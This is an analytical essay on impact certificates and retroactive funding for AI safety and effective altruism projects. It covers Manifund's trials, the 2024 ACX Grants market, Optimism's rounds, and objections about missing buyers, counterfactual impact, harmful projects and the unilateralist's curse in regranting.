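In early 2023, while the forecasting projects were under way, Manifund tried certificates on an Open Philanthropy essay contest about AI, which offered $225,000 in prizes. An author who thought an essay had a 10% chance of winning $50,000 would value it at $5,000, while an investor who thought it had a 20% chance would value it at $10,000. Both could gain if the investor bought the rights to the prize for $7,500.

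Manifund approached the essay contest's entrants itself because it was too late to arrange an official partnership. Only five essays got certificates, none of them won, and Manifund rated the trial 2 out of 10. The essays were already written, so the entrants didn't need investors to fund the work, and selling a certificate could only reduce their financial risk of not winning.

Manifund tried again that winter as an official partner of ChinaTalk, the newsletter its regrantors had supported. The contest offered $6,000 for essays making a bold prediction about China's future. Manifund had expected 50 to 100 entries, but its page of prize rounds lists nine entries. Lily Ottinger won with an essay on a second split between China and Russia. The certificates confused the writers, and according to Manifund, no investors took part.

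The Manifold Community Fund was more ambitious. From late 2023 to February 2024, Manifold offered to pay for projects that helped its users, and it paid $16,000 to 12 projects. Manifund used the fund to test three changes.

Judges made offers every month instead of once at the end. They priced only the work done so far, while certificate owners were also counting on future progress, so nobody accepted an offer before the last round. The judges' comments were useful to the founders, but Manifold's staff took part less each month and delivered the final evaluations a month late.

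The second change was an automated trader that would buy or sell shares at any time, so investors didn't have to find each other. Trading increased, but prices stayed too high. Someone who thought a project was overpriced could bet against it only by selling shares they already owned.

Manifund also dropped the auction and let founders name a price and an amount to raise. This was meant to be simpler, but it confused people more. With an auction, a founder could set a low minimum and let investors push the price up. With a fixed price, a founder who asked for $2,000 could get no more than that, and one who asked for $5,000 might get nothing.

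The fund's best projects had received no money from investors. Manifund concluded that an ordinary prize would have worked just as well.

### The Astral Codex Ten market of 2024

Alexander's next grant round was much larger and gave certificates a more realistic role. He received 351 proposals and gave $1.35 million in ordinary grants to the 33 he liked best. The applicants he turned down could then look for investors. If he had rejected a campaign for an animal rights law because he thought it would fail, an investor who disagreed could fund it and be paid if the law passed.

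Five funders expressed interest in buying the successes: Alexander's own next grant round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, and two of the Long-Term Future Fund's sister funds. One sister fund was for animal welfare, and the other, the Infrastructure Fund, was for building up the effective altruism movement. Anyone could invest this time, but Astral Codex Ten explained that the profits could only go to charity.

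About 140 of the rejected applicants were interested and qualified, and just over 50 completed the paperwork. Twelve projects raised the minimum they needed. They received about $50,000 in total, less than 4% of what Alexander had given directly, and averaged roughly $4,000 each, compared with $41,000 for his grants.

It wasn't a fair contest, because Alexander had already taken the projects that looked best to him. Still, Manifund was disappointed by how few investors took part. Halfway through, a donor named Anton Makiievskyi supplied money to get the market moving, and Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. Makiievskyi added $5,000 for one of them, Jason, whose comments had impressed him. These "micro-regrantors" directed about $17,000 of his money, around a third of the total in the market.

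Most of the volunteers enjoyed themselves, and founders liked getting detailed comments. But some volunteers found the shares and valuations extremely confusing, and others strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit. Since most projects needed more than $500, a volunteer's choice had little effect unless other people agreed. Manifund most liked the part of the round that resembled regranting on a tiny scale.

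Alexander expected the market to be especially useful for AI safety. He found AI safety projects hard to judge and had conflicts of interest, so he warned applicants that he was more likely to leave their projects to investors (*Manifund*, an archive of extracts from his blog). He later wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) that he had passed over several AI alignment proposals that he hadn't been able to evaluate fully.

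The projects that reached their minimum funding included the first year of AI Safety Tokyo, according to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*. Investors also funded Cameron Jones's public Turing test, a game built on the AI model GPT-4. He had to shut down an earlier version because its popularity made it too expensive to run. A third project planned to give students in Bangalore copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. A Manifund staff member expected the Long-Term Future Fund or the Infrastructure Fund to buy its impact certificate if the project went well, because alignment researchers often mention the story when asked how they became interested in the field.

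These projects were modest, and most took little technical knowledge to assess. Alexander couldn't judge the difficult alignment proposals even with expert evaluators to consult, and there was little reason to expect volunteers with $500 each to do better.

### Waiting to be paid

Investors also had to work out how the five funders would set their prices. Manifund quoted Alexander's rule that a fund that would have given $20,000 to an AI safety conference with a 50% chance of success should pay $40,000 for the certificate once the conference had succeeded. But in an example in Manifund's general guide to certificates, the buyer paid the full value of the good done. Under that method, a fund that valued a successful conference at $100,000 would pay the investor $100,000, two and a half times as much. In a long comment thread, readers tried to establish which rule applied, and one suspected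 that the funders would set prices however they liked.

The plan was to judge the projects after about a year, but Alexander was still asking how to do so in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*. He had promised to hold the certificates to the same standard as new applications, but now called this standard "meaningless/underspecified" because finished projects have a record that proposals lack. He considered either asking experts what the results were worth or deceiving them into thinking that each finished project was a new proposal. He thought the deception was closer to his original promise, but couldn't see how to arrange it.

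That summer he opened another grant round. In Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2025)* (2025), he imagined someone from the 2024 market asking whether he had forgotten about them. He admitted that he had, until Chen reminded him a month earlier, and posted a form for requesting payment. In October, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced 42 new grants and said he hadn't got to the certificates yet.

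Neither Alexander nor any of the other four funders seems to have announced payments since. Manifold's users have bet on which certificates will sell for more than investors paid, in a market called *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back*. It will resolve only once the major funds have announced their decisions. Alexander expects his next round in late 2026 or early 2027, so some investors may wait almost three years to sell, or never sell.

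The funders had only expressed interest and had set no money aside. Alexander had also warned investors that he might stop running grant rounds or find new applicants he preferred. An investor who read the terms carefully had little to complain about legally, but future investors offered a similar promise will probably want to know what happened this time.

In 2025 Alexander also planned another way for ACX Grants to share in its grantees' success. Startups would give it a claim on future shares, and other recipients would promise one if their project ever became a company. Some earlier grantees had become valuable businesses, and he wanted to put part of any gains into later rounds. This rewards commercial success, so it does nothing for projects that help people without earning money.

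### Retroactive funding in cryptocurrency

Optimism, the cryptocurrency network that worked with Buterin on his plan for a standing buyer, has also paid for finished work. In its first round, in 2021, it gave $1 million to 58 projects. In its third, in early 2024, it gave 501 projects 30 million of its own tokens, then worth roughly $100 million, which is thousands of times more than the forecasting trial paid out.

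Optimism had some large advantages over a charity. It had set aside a fifth of its initial tokens for these rewards, so it didn't have to persuade donors each year. Many recipients built software for its network, and use of that software left public records, although voters still had to decide how much that use mattered. These developers could also expect further rounds of rewards.

Optimism paid the projects directly, without investors buying certificates first. Its rounds are therefore evidence that a rich and committed buyer can sustain retroactive funding, but they don't show that certificates can finance people who have no money to start with.

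Zcash, another cryptocurrency, has a smaller program in which coinholders vote on grants for finished work. Someone asked whether a project could apply while it was still in testing and its code wasn't public. According to *Coinholder-Directed Retroactive Grants Program Q2 2026* (2026), the program pays only for completed projects whose results the voters can check. Under that rule, the forecasting judges would not have had to argue over Mehta, but he would have received nothing.

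### Manifund changes its approach

At the end of 2023 Manifund still called certificates its most exciting project. It was less excited a few months later, after the Community Fund, the ChinaTalk contest and the 2024 market had all disappointed it. It had struggled to interest investors and had found no case where certificates led to better funding decisions.

In 2026 Chen proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference where the speakers included Christiano, Alexander and Habryka, but nobody signed up. In *What happened to impact markets?*, he writes that Manifund's original plan to prove the idea through small trials "didn't pan out". A small round needs almost as much explaining, evaluating and coordinating as a large one, and people with the judgment of a good startup investor are scarce. He hopes that AI models can now make it easier to price unusual projects.

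Chen still believes that markets are the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. But he now thinks that new AI safety groups could get many of the benefits by registering as ordinary companies. A small fund such as AISTOF could buy shares early. If the company did good work, a large funder such as Coefficient Giving could award it a prize or buy the early investors' shares at a higher price. Courts and accountants already know how to deal with shares, so nobody would have to invent a new kind of certificate.

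Much of the field's work still happens in nonprofits, which can't sell shares. Manifund plans to use imaginary dollars to demonstrate how a market for them would work. It would estimate what groups have achieved, publish the calculations, and try to persuade donors that its estimates are better than anyone else's. It may start by comparing funders, such as Longview and Lightcone Commons, instead of the groups they support.

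Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) gives an early example. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits a fifth of that, $32 million, to Timaeus, which is about 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund reports as its entire regranting budget so far.

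The result depends heavily on the one-fifth figure, which Manifund calls conservative. With one-twentieth instead, the regrantors' stake would be worth $1.9 million. Manifund also leaves out the new shares a company would have sold to raise more money. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of the next three years, the early investors' portion would have shrunk by almost half, and the $7.6 million would become about $3.9 million.

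The calculation also treats money raised as a measure of good done. Coefficient's $160 million is a bet on what Resolution will achieve, and Resolution has barely started. The regrantors spotted a group that the field's largest funder later wanted to support, which is useful to know. But a fund could score just as well by guessing what Coefficient will support next.

A reader of that post suggested a simpler way to reward early donors with real money. If a small funder gives a group $50,000 and a large one later gives it $500,000, the group could repay the small funder's $50,000 out of the larger grant. The small funder would then have a reason to support the projects it expects a larger one to want, instead of holding back. Chen would like any donor who backed an excellent project early to be repaid this way, without having to join a particular program first. Large funders would have to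 agree, and they would in effect be paying for work that someone else had already funded.

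## Objections to impact certificates: missing buyers, counterfactuals and harmful projects

Some of the problems in these trials came from their small size. A larger market would still need buyers with a reason to pay for finished work, and their money would have to change what people do. It would also need a way to stop investors from profiting from projects that are likely to cause harm.

### Missing buyers

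The case against expecting any buyers rests on these premises:

1. Profit-seeking investors fund a project only if they expect someone to buy its certificate.
2. Once the work is finished, its benefits exist whether or not anyone buys the certificate.
3. A fund that can also pay for new work will usually prefer to do that.

So investors should expect no sale, and they won't fund the project.

Suppose a fund promises $50,000 for a good guide to careers in AI safety, and an investor pays someone to write it. The promise is useful until the guide is written. After that, people can read the guide whether or not the fund pays, and the fund would rather spend the $50,000 on something new. Governments face a similar temptation with patents, since it would be cheaper to let everyone copy a drug once a company has developed it. Patent law deals with this by making the government's promise binding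 in advance.

One reply is that a fund saves money by paying for projects after they succeed. According to *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, a fund whose grants succeed one time in ten would save the cost of nine grants and the time spent on nine investigations. The time matters a lot to a funder as short of staff as Coefficient Giving. But the fund saves money only if investors choose projects better than it does, since they have to recover the cost of their failures. Drescher, whose Impact Markets team ran the 2022 forum contest, accepts that rewards would have to rise as fewer projects are paid.

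These savings also give the fund a better reason to make the promise than to keep it, because by the time payment is due, investors have already chosen the projects and covered the losses on those that failed.

A fund can make its commitment binding by giving the money to someone else before the projects start. None of the funders in the 2024 Astral Codex Ten market did this. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* explained that they would receive project descriptions and founders' updates at the end of the year and then decide on a valuation. A fund that sets the price later can keep its promise and still pay almost nothing.

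A binding promise needs a fixed sum and preferably judges who don't work for the fund. The forecasting trial came fairly close to this, and it did pay. But the fund can't use the money if something better turns up. A fixed sum can also attract too many investors, so Astral Codex Ten considered capping investment at the size of the fund, so that a $1 million fund would allow at most $1 million of investment. Investors would then break even on average. But if all the projects were excellent, there wouldn't be enough money to reward them properly, and investors who foresaw this would put in too little.

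Reputation can partly replace a binding promise. Suppose a fund owes investors $50,000, and their trust saves it $20,000 a year in staff time and failed grants. Paying is worthwhile if the fund expects at least three more years of savings. A fund running a single experiment has no such reason to pay. Alexander worried that even in a permanent fund, the employee who values certificates might be praised for keeping costs down and not blamed for slowly driving investors away. Investors who lose money on one fund's promise may also stop trusting other funds, so the fund that breaks its promise bears only part of the damage.

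The rule that winnings must go to charity also makes buying a certificate less of a sacrifice for a fund. The purchase lets a successful investor choose where the money goes next, much as Manifund does when it tops up a good regrantor's budget. But the same rule puts off investors who want a profit for themselves, and under the theory, most of the money was supposed to come from them.

A reader of *What happened to impact markets?* suggested a narrower market, such as one open only to graduates of a particular fellowship. A funder could estimate its cost and set the money aside. Chen found the idea reasonable but noted that "at some point it devolves into a prize". He didn't object to prizes, but he hoped for a single system that could reward good work in any cause. A narrow promise is easier to believe, but it gives investors less chance to find something the funder hadn't thought of, which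 was the main reason to involve them.

Chen's other proposal, to set up AI safety groups as ordinary companies, solves the problem for groups with customers. A company that AI developers pay to test their models can reward its early investors from its revenue, without a philanthropist. A group that gives away its research has no such revenue. Its shares are worth only what a philanthropist might later pay for them, and that philanthropist would still rather fund new work.

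Manifund's estimate of a 53-fold return on imaginary shares in Timaeus doesn't account for this difficulty. Coefficient Giving could fund Resolution's future work without buying out Timaeus's 2023 supporters, who received nothing.

The objection about missing buyers is weak for a buyer like Optimism, which set its money aside at the start. It is much stronger for funders that have only "expressed interest", which are the only kind AI safety projects have been offered on any scale so far.

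### Would the work have happened anyway?

The same reader complained that most of the work funded through an impact market wouldn't be counterfactual. The reasoning is short:

1. A payment does good only if it changes what someone does.
2. A payment made after the work is finished can't change whether that work happened.

If both premises are true, the final buyer's money does no good through the work it pays for, and some of the money goes to people who didn't need encouragement.

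The objection that paying for past work can't change what happened is right about surprise payments. If a foundation unexpectedly gives $1 million to someone who fought malaria ten years ago, the money didn't help prevent any of that malaria. But people can act on a payment they expect. An investor may put $20,000 into a project this year because a fund has promised to buy certificates from successful projects next year, and without that promise the project might never start.

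An offer to buy impact certificates can change what people work on only if they hear about it before they choose, think payment is likely, and have money to live on in the meantime. A new market meets none of these conditions, so its first purchases are mostly advertising for later ones. Christiano and Grace's purchases in 2015 were of this kind, and such advertising does little good if the buyer stops buying soon afterwards.

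Protocol Labs, a technology company that helped develop hypercerts, makes the case for retroactive funding with an example from 2022. When refugees from Ukraine began arriving in Berlin, a nonprofit called ProjectTogether moved staff time and money from its other projects to a new relief alliance. Paying ProjectTogether afterwards could have restored the projects that lost resources, though it couldn't have sped up the response itself. It might also have made other groups readier to act quickly in the next emergency, but only if they learned of the payment and expected to be treated the same way.

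Even a well-known offer pays many people who would have done the work without it. Suppose a fund offers $5,000 for every good introduction to AI safety. Ten people would have written one anyway, and the offer persuades two more. The fund pays $60,000 and gets two extra introductions, at $30,000 each. If the offer had persuaded 20 people instead of two, each extra introduction would have cost $7,500.

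Ordinary grants also fund some work that would have been done anyway, but a grantmaker can ask about an applicant's other options and offer only what the project lacks. A buyer who pays for all the good a project did could pay far more than the project cost, and every seller has a reason to say the money was essential. None of the trials measured how many projects happened because of the prospect of payment. Marcel built The Base Rate Times after every investor had turned him down, though he may still have hoped to sell the certificate later.

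High certificate prices could draw people away from grants. A founder who needs $10,000 for a project worth $100,000 could ask a foundation for that amount, or pay the costs out of savings and sell the certificate for up to $100,000. Where a market is open only to rejected grant applicants, as in 2024, a founder who expects the project to succeed could gain by submitting a weak application in order to be rejected.

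### Who should get the credit

Most AI safety groups have several funders, which makes it harder to work out what any one of them achieved. Suppose a project costs $100,000, of which a foundation gives $80,000 and an investor pays $20,000. A final buyer later values the project's impact at $300,000. The investor gets all $300,000 if they own the whole certificate, but only $60,000 if they own a share in proportion to what they paid.

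To pay only for the difference the investor made, the buyer would have to know whether the foundation would have covered the last $20,000 itself. Funders playing donor chicken face the same uncertainty about each other.

Astral Codex Ten points out that some kinds of credit belong to the people who did the work and can't be sold. A biologist who invents a malaria drug might become chair of a department at Harvard, but Harvard wouldn't offer the post to whoever bought the certificate. And if a child in Kenya builds a water pump for the village, people will be angry when a billionaire who bought the certificate claims to have built it.

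Alexander considered letting people sell only the credit for funding a project, while those who did the work keep the rest. Another option was a fixed split, such as half for the funders and half for the team, which could never sell its share. This matches common sense better, but investors would have less to gain. With an even split, only $150,000 of the $300,000 in the example would be for sale.

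The credit given to Timaeus shows how arbitrary the division can be. Manifund judged that roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute. It then lowered Timaeus's share to a fifth because one founder, Geoffrey Irving, might deserve much of the credit. A half share would have raised the part of Coefficient's grant credited to Timaeus from $32 million to $80 million. If shares had been agreed in advance, everyone would at least have known who got paid, even if some thought the division unfair.

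### Harmful projects

The first two objections say that certificates may achieve little. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that they could make the world worse:

1. If a project turns out well, the owners of its certificate can sell it at a profit.
2. If it does harm, the certificate is worth nothing, just as if the project had achieved nothing.
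3. Investors who care only about profit will therefore treat a disaster like a harmless failure.

It follows that they will fund some projects that everyone, including the investors, expects to do more harm than good.

Take a project that costs $20,000 and has an even chance of doing $100,000 worth of good or $300,000 worth of harm.

| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the world | Price of the certificate |
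|---|---|---|---|
| The project works | 50% | $100,000 of good | $100,000 |
| The project backfires | 50% | $300,000 of harm | $0 |
| Average | | $100,000 of harm | $50,000 |

Suppose a project is equally likely to do $100,000 of good or $300,000 of harm. A philanthropist would refuse to fund it even if it were free, because it does $100,000 of net harm on average. But an investor who buys the whole certificate for $20,000 makes $30,000 on average, because the certificate's price can't fall below zero. If the possible harm were $3 million, the average net harm would rise to $1.45 million, but the certificate would still be worth $50,000.

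Drescher calls this problem "distribution mismatch", because the possible profits are distributed very differently from the possible effects on the world. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think Ryan Carey was probably the first to point it out. Carey later worried that a public list of regrantors would help people with harmful projects.

They were most concerned about AI, biotechnology and efforts to expand the effective altruism movement. A project meant to make AI safer might publish a dangerous idea, speed up the technology or intensify the race between companies. Ofer believes that most projects with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe also have a substantial chance of causing one. Drescher found this view unusual and thought most writing about such risks had few ways of doing harm. The example in the table is close to typical if Ofer is right, but rare if Drescher is.

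In AI safety, people may also never agree on whether a project's result was good or bad, a problem the table leaves out. Ofer used OpenAI as an example, without claiming that it was harmful. Many effective altruists thought it was, but it might still turn out to be extremely beneficial. If investors at its founding had seen a 10% chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion for its certificate, the certificate would have been worth about $100 million. It could have been worth that much even if everyone at the time had thought founding OpenAI was a mistake.

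When funders disagree about a project, the one who values it most sets the certificate's price. Suppose nine funds conclude that a project did $300,000 worth of harm, and a tenth fund concludes that it did $100,000 worth of good. The owner sells the certificate to the tenth fund for $100,000, and the other nine can't bid the price down. An ordinary grant also needs only one willing funder, but that funder has to like the plan before anyone knows how it will turn out. Certificates give a project another chance at funding after the outcome is known, when a bad plan that got lucky can look like a good one.

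Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also applied the argument to the people building impact markets. If a market did a lot of good, its founders might sell certificates for having created it, and if it did harm, they would lose little. The two therefore wanted funders to pay for such work only in advance and never to buy certificates for it. They also thought nobody should launch a market without rough agreement among effective altruists.

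Drescher's team had already launched an impact market and wasn't sure how to measure agreement. It had also accepted contest entries about impact markets. The team offered to exclude such entries in future, but said a complete ban would stop it from rewarding people who made the markets safer.

### Limited liability

In the comments, Chen asked how this differed from ordinary business, where shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much damage the company does. He expected impact markets to do better than ordinary ones, since the final buyers would at least be trying to do good. Another reader noted that owners once had full liability, and that the usual argument for limiting it is that people would otherwise start too few ventures.

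A business usually grows if it works and shuts down if it doesn't, and people it harms can sue. These checks don't help much with the projects that worried Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, in which a single experiment or publication could do lasting damage. Ofer added that certificates could fund things no ordinary investor wants, such as an aggressive recruitment campaign for effective altruism, or a public list of the virology experiments that campaigners most want to stop.

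Selection makes this worse, because a project that gets money only because an impact market exists is one that every ordinary funder has passed over. Ofer therefore thought such a project more likely than others to be harmful. In the 2024 market, investors similarly chose among proposals Alexander had turned down, though the ones they funded were modest.

The comparison shows that the problem isn't unique to certificates. A share price can't fall below zero either, so Chen's later plan for AI safety groups to sell company shares wouldn't remove the problem.

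### Making investors pay for harm

Other readers of Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post wanted investors to have more to lose. One proposed a deposit, which the final buyer could destroy if the project turned out to be harmful. In the table's example, the investor would lose the deposit half the time, so a deposit above $60,000 would turn the average profit of $30,000 into a loss.

Much larger deposits are needed to deter investors from projects that carry a small risk of disaster. Suppose another $20,000 project has a 99% chance of doing $100,000 worth of good and a 1% chance of doing $100 million worth of harm. The investor makes $79,000 on average, and only a deposit of more than $7.9 million would turn that into an average loss. Few investors could afford such a deposit, and requiring one would also stop many good projects.

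Compulsory insurance would spread the cost. The insurer would have to estimate the risk, and a trusted board would decide afterwards how much harm the project had done. Insuring the project in the table would cost at least $150,000, which is half of $300,000, so nobody would fund it. Insurance works when the insurer can pay for the damage, but no insurer could pay for the catastrophes that most worry people in AI safety.

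Betting against a harmful project's certificate doesn't work, because the certificate in the table is worth $50,000 to an investor. Anyone who sells it for less because the project is harmful will lose money on average.

### Curated markets

Market organizers can also refuse to list dangerous projects. Drescher's team ran its contest on a website it could switch off, and it was ready to hide certificates, cap their value or limit resale. It offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt seats on a committee that would vet entries. Drescher also thought that articles and papers were better suited to certificates than outreach or new organizations, whose effects have no clear owner.

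But someone still has to recognize the dangerous projects. A member of the team thought Alexei Turchin's *The future of nuclear war* might be the riskiest entry, because it could give ideas to people who wanted to cause harm. The same person thought it could also be the most valuable, and hadn't yet studied it in detail. Asking others for warnings helps only a little, because colleagues tend to avoid criticizing each other in public and a warning can draw attention to a dangerous idea.

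Organizers may also be reluctant to close a market when that would make their investors' certificates worthless. Even if they are strict, someone else can open a laxer market. One reader replied that charitable buyers wouldn't use a laxer market, and that certificates are worthless without those buyers. This is reassuring only if all the buyers are careful.

Another reader suggested using certificates for causes such as health and education but not for existential risks. That would avoid most of the danger Ofer and Cotton-Barratt describe, but would also exclude much of AI safety.

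### Attributed impact

Drescher's main answer was a rule for final buyers called attributed impact. A buyer estimates both what the project could have been expected to achieve before it began and what it actually achieved, and pays for the lower of the two. The project in the table has an expected value of minus $100,000, so its certificate is worth nothing even if it succeeds. An investor who expects every buyer to follow the rule won't fund the project.

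Taken literally, the rule also discourages good long shots. A project with a one-in-ten chance of doing $1 million worth of good, and no risk of harm, has an ex ante value of $100,000, so a buyer will pay at most that much if it succeeds. An investor at the start has only a one-in-ten chance of receiving that payment, which makes the certificate worth only $10,000 to them. If the project costs $30,000, investors won't fund it, even though its expected good is worth more than three times its cost.

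A buyer can avoid this by using the ex ante value only to rule out projects that looked harmful at the start, and paying the others for what they achieved. Drescher's short version of the rule is close to this.

Either way, buyers have to go back to judging plans, which retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander thought spotting possible bad effects was at least somewhat easier than predicting success.

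Judging a project's ex ante value becomes harder once the buyer knows the outcome. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt warn that hindsight can make a lucky gamble look like a sensible plan. The project in the table had a 50% chance of backfiring. If it succeeds and a buyer then concludes that the risk was only 20%, its ex ante value appears to have been $20,000, and it passes the test. It would pass with any estimate below 25%.

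One reader, whom Ofer had persuaded to take the problem seriously, suggested that founders publish their plans so that final buyers could object before work started. This would protect against hindsight, but buyers would have to read every plan, which Alexander had thought too slow for his own rounds.

Founders can also change their plans. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt feared that someone would start with a safe project and later add a dangerous one. Drescher answered that the certificate describes only the original project, so it wouldn't cover the new work. But the forecasting judges valued Mehta's marketplace even though it had little to do with his original proposal.

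The rule's greatest weakness is that nobody can make every buyer follow it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expected some funders to prefer something simpler, such as buying whatever impact they like. Drescher replied that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already reward dangerous work, and that long-running prizes don't seem to have caused catastrophes. Ofer answered that few people now expect a retroactive payment for work on existential risks, and that a successful market would lead well-meaning people to expect one, even if they would never have responded to a stranger on Twitter.

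For now, the shortage of buyers limits the danger. Drescher doubted that investors would put much money into a project unless major funders had already said they wanted that kind of work. If all the careful funders refuse to buy the certificate in the table, an investor needs to expect at least a 40% chance that a careless one will pay $100,000 for a success. After the 2024 market, few investors would expect such good odds even for a project that everyone likes. But ending the shortage by bringing in many rich buyers would make it more likely that one of them pays for a harmful project that happened to turn out well.

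## Harmful grants when many grantmakers act independently

A harmful project can get funded even without a market in certificates. If any one of ten regrantors can fund it, only one has to wrongly believe it will do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and modeled it mathematically. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

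### The curse in numbers

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people who want to do good can each act without the others' agreement, and each makes independent errors in judging whether the action would help. If enough of them evaluate a bad idea, one will probably overestimate it badly and go ahead, even if nobody is unusually optimistic by temperament. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value.

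Suppose a project's true value, after subtracting its cost, is −1. Each grantmaker's estimate has a standard error of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. Someone who funds every project with a positive estimate will fund this one only if they overestimate it by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N grantmakers does so is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

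This comes to about 50% for four grantmakers, 58% for five and 82% for ten.

Now suppose each of the ten funds the project only if their estimate is above about 1.1. The chance that it gets funded falls back to 16%. A good project worth +1 still gets funded almost every time, because only one of the ten estimates has to be above the bar. A single grantmaker with a bar of zero would fund that project 84% of the time. Ten cautious grantmakers therefore do better than one, so the curse is not an argument for having only one.

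| Who has to be in favor | Chance that a project worth −1 gets money | Chance that a project worth +1 gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One grantmaker, deciding alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of ten | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| Any one of ten, with a bar of 1.1 | 16% | 99.8% |
| Any three of ten | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| The ten on average | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| All ten | Almost 0% | 18% |

Averaging the ten estimates works very well because high and low errors cancel. But all ten people have to study the project, and the applicant has to wait for the slowest.

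Requiring three backers works almost as well as the higher bar, and small budgets can have the same effect without any rule. If a project needs $120,000 and no regrantor can spare more than $50,000, at least three have to fund it. But three backers who all trust the same person's judgment provide little more protection than one. Becker recalls in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that other regrantors endorsed or deferred to his reasoning on four projects.

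Shared errors reduce the curse but also make group decisions less reliable. If half the variance in the ten grantmakers' errors comes from a mistake they all share, such as believing the same flawed argument, the chance that at least one funds the bad project falls from 82% to 54%. But the chance that their average estimate is positive rises from 0.1% to 9%.

Real evaluators are somewhere between full independence and full agreement. Scott Alexander recruited five people to judge the biology proposals in his first grant round, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.55, according to Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*. Some of that agreement presumably reflected the quality of the proposals, so the evaluators' errors were probably less correlated than their ratings. On three proposals, one evaluator gave the highest possible rating and another the lowest. In some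 disagreements, one evaluator liked an idea because it would let people do many things with viruses, while another pointed out that bioterrorism was one of them.

The chance of a bad grant also depends on how many grantmakers look at the project. If only three of the ten see it, the chance is 40%. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, the program had 13 regrantors in 2025 and could grow to 35. If every regrantor considered the bad project and used a bar of zero, that growth would raise the chance from 89% to 99.8%. To bring it back to 16%, each of the 35 would need a bar of about 1.6. Applicants can increase the number of grantmakers who see a project by asking one regrantor after another, which was one argument for keeping the Future Fund's list of regrantors secret.

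But a regrantor who has discovered an unknown student may be the only person considering funding them. If this regrantor sets a bar of 1.1 because nine others might be looking too, a project worth +1 has only a 46% chance of being funded. Regrantors need to know how many others have considered a project to judge how cautious to be, but they often don't know this.

### Remedies, and the opposite mistake

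Bostrom and colleagues think people in this situation should hold back just enough to cancel out the bias towards acting. They first suggest doing this by sharing and discussing evidence. This won't always work, because people may not know who else could act, they may still disagree after a long discussion, and the evidence may be dangerous to spread.

Grantmakers can also adjust their estimates without talking to anyone. Funding a project changes the outcome only if nobody else would have funded it, so grantmakers should ask how good the project is likely to be if everyone else who considered it said no. In the paper's example, where projects are worth zero on average and vary as much as the estimates do, the best bar for funding is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* recommends the same reasoning, but adds that it's often easier to ask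 the other grantmakers what they know.

The third remedy is to let the group or one of its members decide, even if some members still disagree. People can follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because the others could no longer act. In the ten-person example, the chance of funding the bad project would return to 16%. The paper doesn't recommend this rule, since the tallest person might have poor judgment and nobody would accept it. A vote limits the influence of one extreme opinion.

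It isn't obvious who should vote. People who think an idea is bad may never put themselves in a position to carry it out, so a vote among those who can act may favor the idea. For example, a vote among regrantors on an AI protest campaign would leave out most of the policy staff whose work the campaign might disrupt.

Some effective altruist donors once discussed a league whose members could collectively veto each other's donations. The person who suggested it saw that members might quit to make a vetoed donation, and thought a cash deposit might stop them from quitting.

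Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If any one of ten people can block a project, a project worth +1 gets through only 18% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse, in which the most pessimistic person decides instead of the most optimistic. A foundation faces a version of this problem when several managers must approve each grant. Coefficient Giving reduced the problem by cutting the number of people who must approve a typical grant.

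Daniel Ellsberg's case is an objection to this caution. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to it would presumably have voted against the leak. The paper replies that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. It also accepts that where people are already too reluctant to act alone, more deference would make things worse. Critics of central AI safety funders think those funders are already too reluctant, so these critics could accept the paper's mathematics and still want more regranting.

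### Which AI safety grants could do harm

Most bad grants only waste money. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) says that the Long-Term Future Fund and other funders reject projects mainly because the likely results don't justify the cost. But some AI safety projects could leave the world worse off even if they cost nothing.

One danger is that a safety project speeds up AI capabilities. Linch describes an application full of buzzwords, with a few endorsements from people in the field. After careful reading and discussion, the reviewers couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research. A regrantor who relied on the endorsements might have funded it.

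It's unclear how much damage a small research grant could do this way. Another manager of the Long-Term Future Fund argued in 2023 that most of the AI advances made by people worried about safety had come from projects that openly aimed to improve capabilities. The main exception was some early work on training language models with human feedback, which helped make them commercially useful. If so, funders should worry more about what an organization or its staff might do later than about accidental discoveries in a student's safety project.

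A dispute over the research group Epoch AI shows how this can happen. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022 and left in 2025 to lead Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) describes the angry reaction to its launch. Some people in AI safety thought Mechanize was using research that safety donors had paid for, though at least one of them admitted not knowing which results it used.

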